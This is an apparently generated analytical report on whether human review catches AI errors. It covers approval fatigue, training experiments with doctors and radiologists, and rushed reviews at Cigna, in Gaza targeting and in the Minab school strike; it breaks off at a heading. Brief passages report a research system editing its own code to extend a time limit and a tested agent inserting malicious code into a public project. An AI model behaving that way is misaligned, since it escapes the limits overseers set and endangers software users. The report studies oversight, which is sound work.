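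Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that oversight may get worse the longer a person does it. An agent that repeatedly asks for permission can cause approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless ones could teach the agents to produce plans that are easy to approve, which would make users even more careless.

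This last step is a prediction, and some of the other evidence comes from users' own reports or from studies of other kinds of AI. Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent. Some may object that people will learn to judge agents as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. Their remedies include breaks, regular work without AI and deliberately planted errors, so they too believe that better conditions could make review more effective.

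### What critics would put in its place

Green wants the main human decision to come earlier, when an agency chooses whether to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify its choice in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be forbidden however accurate the system was. For other uses, the roles of people and algorithms would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far evidence shows that the algorithm can be trusted, given the stakes.

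| | Little individual judgement needed | Much individual judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Where people would work with an algorithm, Green would require proof that the combination improves decisions. Developers would first test it on members of the public in a laboratory, and then on the professionals who would use it. In his view, everyone should assume that an agency's reviewers would be ineffective until it had such evidence. None of the policies he studied required such a test before use.

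A basic test need not be large. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Making the test realistic is harder. Reviewers who see an error in every fifth case will stay more alert than those who see one in every 200, and a test with 100 errors at the lower rate would need 20,000 cases. Tests before release will therefore tend to overstate how well review will work in daily use. Green would also require agencies to keep monitoring their reviewers after adoption, which could reveal a later decline.

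Limits on what a system may do work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that has no access to a company's payment system cannot send money, even if a tired user approves the transfer. But the agent must not be able to change these limits itself. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, the system tried to edit its code to extend a time limit instead of making its experiment run faster. Users also have to foresee which limits they will need, and each restriction reduces what the agent can do for them.

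Green thinks written justifications would also make it harder for leaders and suppliers to blame an employee, because the debate after a failure would turn to whether the agency should have adopted the system. Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between the developers who design an agent and the organisations that decide where to use it.

These proposals still depend on human judgement. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's approval before using surveillance technology, and Green offers this as an example to follow. But councillors would rely on a report from the department that wants the technology. OpenAI's launch of a sycophantic model shows that people can also wrongly approve a whole system. Still, councillors consider one system at length and have the power to refuse it, whereas reviewers check thousands of outputs for a few minutes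 each.

### The case for keeping human review

Defenders of human review can point to errors it has caught. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect and abuse to investigate. The staff were able to override many of its mistakes. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent under test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code after a student warned that it was harmful. These cases do not show how often reviewers catch errors, but they count against the claim that people cannot do the job at all.

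People and AI can also do well together on a large scale. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when the usual two radiologists read each scan. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. The trial did not include a group screened by AI alone, so it shows that AI improved screening but not how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected.

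Removing reviewers would also leave some failures with no check. Reviewers who catch only 20% of errors still spare one in five of the people those errors would have harmed, provided they rarely override correct decisions. A person may also notice a problem that nobody thought to write an automated test for, as OpenAI's testers did when its new model felt slightly off. For these reasons, the critics do not propose letting AI systems run alone. Green explicitly rejects that option, and Passi and Singh say that agents will always need human oversight.

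Defenders and critics of human review still disagree about what to do when it is weak. Defenders can say that many organisations have tried only a poorly supported version, with three-minute deadlines and managers who discourage overrides, and that poor results are a reason to spend more. Critics can answer that the money might achieve more elsewhere. In a month with 10,000 outputs and 200 errors, reviewing every output for three minutes takes 500 hours and, at a catch rate of 60%, corrects 120 errors. If engineers could halve the error rate in the same 500 hours, they would prevent only 100 errors that month, but the fix would keep preventing errors in later months without further work. An organisation may need both review and repair, especially while the repair is under way. More money for review is easiest to justify where errors are hard to fix at the source and better-prepared reviewers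 catch noticeably more of them.

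## Does training make reviewers catch more AI errors?

The most direct way to measure how much training increases the share of AI errors that reviewers catch is to train some reviewers, leave others untrained and give both groups the same wrong outputs. Few experiments on AI and human judgement do this. Most either train everyone or compare experts with beginners, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

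### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which is likely more than most employees will ever get. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources.

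Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other half received six recommendations, three of which contained errors the researchers had deliberately added. Both groups worked on the same cases, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). For each case, doctors had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

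Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors didn't lower scores in those cases, the gap in the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice hurt only those who read it, their gap in the cases with flawed advice was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a doctor who noticed one error may have begun to distrust the sound advice too, and some of the loss would then have occurred in the other three cases.

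The trial shows that automation bias can persist after a fairly long course. It cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it. If untrained doctors would have lost 45 points on the flawed cases, the training prevented more than a third of the harm. If they would have lost 28, it prevented none, and the published results would look the same either way. The registration mentions no practice on known errors, so the trial provides little evidence about that kind of training. Sánchez appraised the trial alongside other studies of how AI can impair diagnosis and concluded that they do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

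Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a wrong entry in a textbook, or hears a confident but mistaken opinion from a colleague, may do worse as well. The trial can't settle this because nobody in it received the same errors from a person. A third group, given the same wrong recommendations under a senior doctor's name, would have helped. If the doctors were misled by ordinary trust in a usually reliable source, training about language models would address only part of the problem, and practice in checking any suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings would be more useful.

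### The same training with sound advice

The same team ran a trial in which some trained doctors had no AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors who could use a language model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points among the 58 doctors who finished. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

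All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial measures the value of having the model, not the value of training. The researchers present the result as showing a critical need for AI education, which is more than this design can support. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 barely helped American doctors, and one proposed explanation was that they had little skill in prompting it. The larger gain in Pakistan looks like a success for training by comparison, but the American doctors without AI already scored 74%, so the Pakistani doctors had far more to gain from any kind of help.

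The model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it, so the doctors must have rejected, or failed to look for, much sound advice. Together with the other trial, this suggests that they had trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones. A course that only made them more suspicious would have raised their scores where the advice was flawed but lowered them where it was sound.

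### Whether experience protects reviewers

Expertise in the subject takes years to acquire. Studies comparing beginners with experts give some idea of how much it helps when the AI is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

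| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the 40 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The figures for wrong suggestions are catch rates, and the most experienced group's rate was more than twice the beginners'. The last column is calculated from the other two. A reviewer who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right on 70% of the 40 scans, so the beginners' review made the results worse and the most experienced group's review barely improved them. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

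The drop in accuracy may exaggerate the AI's influence because it comes from comparing different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read anyway. A Swedish study shows how much the difficulty of the images can matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each one as normal, as an acute infection or as having fluid behind the eardrum. They then went through the same photographs again with diagnostic probabilities from an invented AI system, which favoured the wrong answer for three of the photographs.

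Even without the AI, participants were right on only 41% of those three pictures, compared with 67% of the others, so the useful comparison is between the two readings of the same three pictures.

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 |
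| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 |

The most experienced doctors lost about as much accuracy as the students, but they finished with twice the students' accuracy because they had started well ahead. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often. Across all participants, the AI contradicted 322 right answers, and people gave up 174 of them (54%). Doctors with up to five years' experience gave up about 55% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, compared with about 47% for those with 11 or more years. The two findings are compatible because experienced doctors had more right answers to lose, so giving up a slightly smaller share could still lower their accuracy by about as much.

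Some of this switching had nothing to do with the AI. Participants changed a correct first answer 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with it, presumably because they were unsure. The study also used only three misleading pictures, and other pictures might have produced a different pattern.

The largest reported advantage for trained clinicians comes from one of the smallest studies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians written records of children and, for some of them, an AI tool that highlighted behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 66.67% of the time and trainees were never right. The percentages imply four right decisions out of six for the qualified clinicians and none out of four for the trainees. When the tool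 was right, the trainees did better than the qualified clinicians, 68.75% against 56.25%. The qualified clinicians may have taken less notice of the tool's advice, whether good or bad, which would explain both results.

Other studies agree with the mammography experiment that reviewers with more training do better, but the size of their advantage varies widely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong AI feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted the AI less. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much larger advantage among 20 radiology residents who judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower for residents at the higher level of training, though the researchers say this needs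 to be confirmed in larger groups.

Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were also wrong in 66.0% of cases and the online recruits in 75.5%. When the AI also gave its reasoning, without highlighting parts of the material, the groups did not differ significantly. A plausible written argument may have reduced the tutors' advantage, though a non-significant difference is weak evidence that they had no advantage.

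Subject knowledge therefore seems to help reviewers catch more errors, though the size of the effect varies widely. Even the best-qualified reviewers in the mammography study missed more than half of the errors. Employers can use these findings to decide who should review an output, but not what to teach those reviewers.

### What general AI courses change

General AI literacy courses are cheap and quick to run. Researchers have found that these courses change what people report about themselves and how they use a chatbot, but have found less evidence that people reject more wrong answers afterwards.

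*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model being trained. The 141 people who took it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group, a moderate difference of a little over half a standard deviation. But people who rate their own knowledge more highly do not necessarily check more carefully, and overconfidence would make a reviewer worse.

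*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. The researchers argue that courses should teach people both how AI works and how to question its answers in practice, and that evaluators should measure behaviour as well as self-reports. Pupils doing a science exercise differ greatly from professional reviewers, but the advice about measurement applies to both.

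Training may change how people behave without improving their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by usefulness in survival puzzles, first alone and then after discussing them with GPT-4o. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned how to counter this tendency, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

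After the specific lesson, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same position in the ranking (odds ratio 0.26). However, it repeated users' wrong items somewhere in its list as often as before, and the specific lesson did not improve the final rankings. Because both groups had some training, the experiment can't show how much either course helps compared with no training. It also shows a problem particular to chatbots, since a reviewer who discusses a case with one may introduce an error into its answer and then take that answer as confirmation.

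Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them work through a case with a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 ranked the possible diagnoses more accurately after using the chatbot and 26 less accurately. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy had not changed said it had. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. This study also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the lecture helped.

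Other results are more favourable. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which carefully designed training, given before people started work with an AI model, reduced both kinds of misplaced reliance. It adds that AI literacy lessons worked only for people with certain characteristics. An organisation that gives a varied workforce a single course should therefore expect it to work for only some employees, and would have to test them to find out which.

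### Practice on the system's own errors

An older series of experiments on industrial control comes closer to the comparison reviewers need. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click to see each reading, so the researchers could measure how much they checked.

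Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran one of these experiments with 24 students in 2008 (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults that occurred during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that made no mistakes.

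In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had met such failures in training. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight people and two people. When the aid missed another fault later on, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. Experiencing one real failure had evidently helped the warned students more than the warning had.

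At the end of the session the aid did raise the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised on missed alarms did no better than the others. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, where students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

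People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. This is sensible, because a system may be good at one task and poor at another, but it makes training harder. A law firm that drills its staff on invented citations may reduce their commission errors but leave them just as likely to overlook a precedent that the draft omits. Training has to cover every important kind of failure, including cases where the system leaves something out.

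In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* used the same simulation in a larger experiment to test how well people resist a wrong diagnosis. The 88 students first had to learn to find faults by hand and pass a test. All were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail. The difference of 16 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 29. The result is compatible with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, since two of the 44 students who had seen a failure still followed the wrong advice.

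It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Among students who saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, six of the 22 who had not seen an early failure followed the wrong advice, while none of the 22 who had seen one did. Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses first, the figures were three and two. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. But a reviewer of a reliable system may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors, far more than this experiment tested.

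The researchers also did not measure false overrides. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and over the next two hours their trust never recovered to the level of the other group. Distrust did little harm in this task, because students could verify a diagnosis completely with a few clicks. A radiologist or a benefits officer often has no such check, and might respond to frightening examples by rejecting correct outputs. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that failures affect users more strongly than good experiences do. Training made up mostly of errors could therefore make people trust the system too little, so it should include plenty of correct outputs as well.

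Reichenbach and colleagues also found that, of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the relevant readings. The other five had opened every reading they needed, but four of them seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. An office system that logs which records a reviewer opened would count all five as having done a complete check, but feedback on whether the final judgement was right would expose the problem.

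*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests that clinicians train on simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. The suggestion is reasonable, but the best direct evidence for it comes from students monitoring a simulated spacecraft rather than clinicians.

### Learning by making mistakes

A related method, error management training, deals with the learner's own mistakes. Trainees receive basic information and then work on difficult tasks with little guidance, so they are almost certain to make errors. The trainer tells them to expect errors and treat them as information, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Conventional training gives step-by-step instructions so that trainees avoid errors. A third method lets trainees explore freely but does not encourage errors.

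*Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Overall, people given error management training scored an average of 0.44 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d = 0.44) than people who trained another way. This puts the average error management trainee ahead of about 67% of the comparison group.

The benefit depended heavily on when and how trainees were tested. They did no better during the training itself, so a manager who judged the course by their performance that day might cancel it. On later tasks, their advantage was small (0.20) when the task resembled the practice tasks and large (0.80) when it required a new solution. Keith and Frese think the training works because people who run into errors have to stop and think about the cause, and also learn to control their frustration. Such training would suit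 reviewers, who cannot rehearse every fault that an AI system may produce. Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies for the same reason.

This evidence only partly applies to reviewing AI output. Twenty-one of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used decision-making tasks on a computer. In one of those three, people told to avoid errors did half a standard deviation better than the error management group. None of the studies had an untrained control group, so the meta-analysis shows which training works better but not how much any of it helps compared with no training.

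Another difficulty is that reviewers may not see their mistakes. Someone learning a word processor can see on the screen that a table is in the wrong place, but someone who approves a wrong diagnosis sees nothing unusual. Studies found an advantage of 0.56 on tasks with clear feedback and no significant advantage on tasks with unclear feedback, although the difference between the two sets of studies fell just short of statistical significance. Trainers could provide the missing feedback by using past cases with known answers and telling reviewers, soon after each decision, what they had missed and what they had wrongly rejected.

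Keith and Frese describe one experiment, outside their meta-analysis, that resembles reviewing more closely. Firefighters studied accounts of real incidents, and one group's accounts included mistakes by the officer in charge, such as underestimating the resources needed. That group then identified more problems in new scenarios than firefighters who had studied only successes. Reviewers who study an AI system's past failures also learn from someone else's mistakes.

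### The trial that is missing

Training that lets people encounter a system's errors and then tells them what they missed has the best evidence of helping them catch more errors, but that evidence comes from small experiments with students. The evidence for general AI literacy training is weaker, and in the trial with the longest course, trained doctors were still highly vulnerable to wrong advice. An organisation that has to act now would do best to spend its training time having reviewers practise on its own system's failures, with a general course as a short introduction.

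To settle the matter, a trial would have to randomly assign working reviewers to a general course, practice on errors with feedback, or no extra training. Researchers would then insert errors of several kinds into the reviewers' ordinary work at a realistic rate, and repeat the test some months later. They would report false overrides as well as the catch rate. Some errors should be of kinds the training never covered, to show whether reviewers had learned a general skill or a list of known faults.

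A large organisation could run such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 errors in each group. At an error rate of 2%, that means roughly 8,500 outputs in each group, which 20 reviewers checking 50 a day could get through in about nine working days. The real number would be higher, because some reviewers are more careful than others, so errors seen by the same person are not independent tests. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has already recruited 72 trained doctors to test warning signals about AI advice. A similar trial that left some doctors untrained until the end would show the effect of the training itself.

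## Does more time per case make review better?

Reviewers who know what an error looks like still need time to look for it. Some contract raters had three minutes for each answer, and some organisations have carried out their checks in only seconds. More time helps only if reviewers have evidence to examine and use the time to examine it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches, and a former company doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

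Cigna had built the software behind the denials more than a decade earlier, around a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial. This was not AI in today's sense. Former employees said that the doctors who signed the denials did not see patient records.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full-time for two months.

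Cigna had little financial reason to employ them. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost of a $200 full review.

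Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care. Members of its health plans later sued in federal court in California, alleging that Cigna had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly, as state rules require. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna answered that it uses the technology to verify coding.

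One patient's appeal suggests that a slower review could also go wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds but applied a bad rule. Most such mistakes would never be found, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

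### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, described a similar pace in choosing people to bomb. Six Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used an AI-based program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

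If that rate held across all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them. Checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them, because a man with no link to a militant group would pass whether the officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on the check. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the program's choices. Spending 20 minutes on that intelligence for each of the 37,000 people would have taken about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 analysts. A proper check was therefore possible, but it would have slowed the bombing considerably.

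The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the software is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Those directives could exist even if some officers examined targets for only seconds, but the two sides also disagree about what the software does.

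Outsiders have not been able to settle the dispute, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded in September that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who spent longer with the same faulty data would still miss some errors.

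### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

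The fullest account so far is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore still had its old military label when it entered the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan strikes.

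The officials described several other failures. The government demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, rather than the hours staff had needed in earlier conflicts. Some military personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

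People close to the events disagree about how much AI is to blame. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials blamed humans for supplying Maven with stale data, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude among other tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, and that a human makes the final decision (Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

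More time could plausibly have helped at Minab, because the evidence was easy to find. The school had its own website, and images from 2018 showed painted walls and play markings. Another 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, or one day's work for about 31 people. But they would have had to look beyond the database, because rereading the entry in Maven would have shown them the same wrong label.

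Steven Feldstein and Larry Lewis, both former government advisers, emphasised different problems when they spoke to O'Connor. Feldstein said that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on a target, so mistakes are bound to follow. Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thought the biggest risk was that nobody assesses the results afterwards, which leaves false assumptions unchallenged. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which gives reviewers more information but not more time.

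### Ten seconds to judge a tumour

None of these cases compares fast and slow reviews of the same material. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, made that comparison with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

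The AI system was real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The table gives the average distance between the experts' estimates and the true percentage.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

AI made the estimates more accurate on average. When experts worked alone, the countdown made their estimates less accurate, though the effect was barely statistically significant. With AI, the drop in accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant. AI may have partly reduced the effect of time pressure, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

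The researchers also looked for cases in which wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a right answer. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI's advice and got the answer wrong. In another 29, the advice corrected a wrong answer. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, experts who followed its advice across the 25% threshold lost more right answers than they gained.

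The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The chance that an expert gives up a right answer when the AI contradicts it must therefore be higher than 7%.

These reversals were equally common with and without a countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. With so few reversals, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction, so the result is compatible with time pressure raising the rate from 7% to 11%.

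Under time pressure, the reversed answers missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that hurrying made the errors more severe. This finding is also uncertain, because it rests on two groups of 19 estimates that varied widely. The observed difference was 8.4 points, but a rough calculation gives a plausible range of −4 to 21, and the researchers treated these figures as descriptive.

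The design may have understated the effect of hurrying. Pathologists normally make this estimate with a brief look, because counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so ten seconds may not have been much less than they would usually take. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that deadlines in practice come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. They also thought that the experts might have taken less care than with real patients, since the images came without clinical background.

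### How far reviewers move towards the AI

Counting reversed answers misses smaller shifts. An expert who moves from 40% to 55% because of the AI has not crossed the 25% line but has still followed its advice part of the way. Researchers measure such shifts with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 70%, and the pathologist settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the pathologist had reacted against the advice and lowered the estimate to 25%, the result would be −0.5. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

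Giving advice a high weight is not necessarily a mistake. If the adviser is as good as the person and judges independently, it is usually sensible to move about halfway towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average, so people often make too little use of advice.

In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI averaged 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference. The researchers used a modified measure that always falls between 0 and 1:

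reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This measure also gives 0.5 for the pathologist who moves from 40% to 55%. But the pathologist who drops from 40% to 25% scores 0.25, as if they had partly followed the advice. So if time pressure only made experts' second estimates more erratic, they would still appear to rely more on the AI.

However, a separate statistical model also suggested that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. It estimated how much their first estimates and the AI's advice each contributed to their final answers. The AI's contribution rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while that of their first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This shift may have been partly reasonable, since the experts' own estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. But they also relied more on the AI's bad advice, which is dangerous. Among the reversed answers,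 reliance was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it, according to the earlier report.

Professional experience appeared to affect reliance more than the countdown did. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, for a predicted gap of 0.18 between experts with less than five years and those with more than 15. That gap is three times the effect of the countdown, but only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group.

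### Why hurried people sometimes rely on AI less

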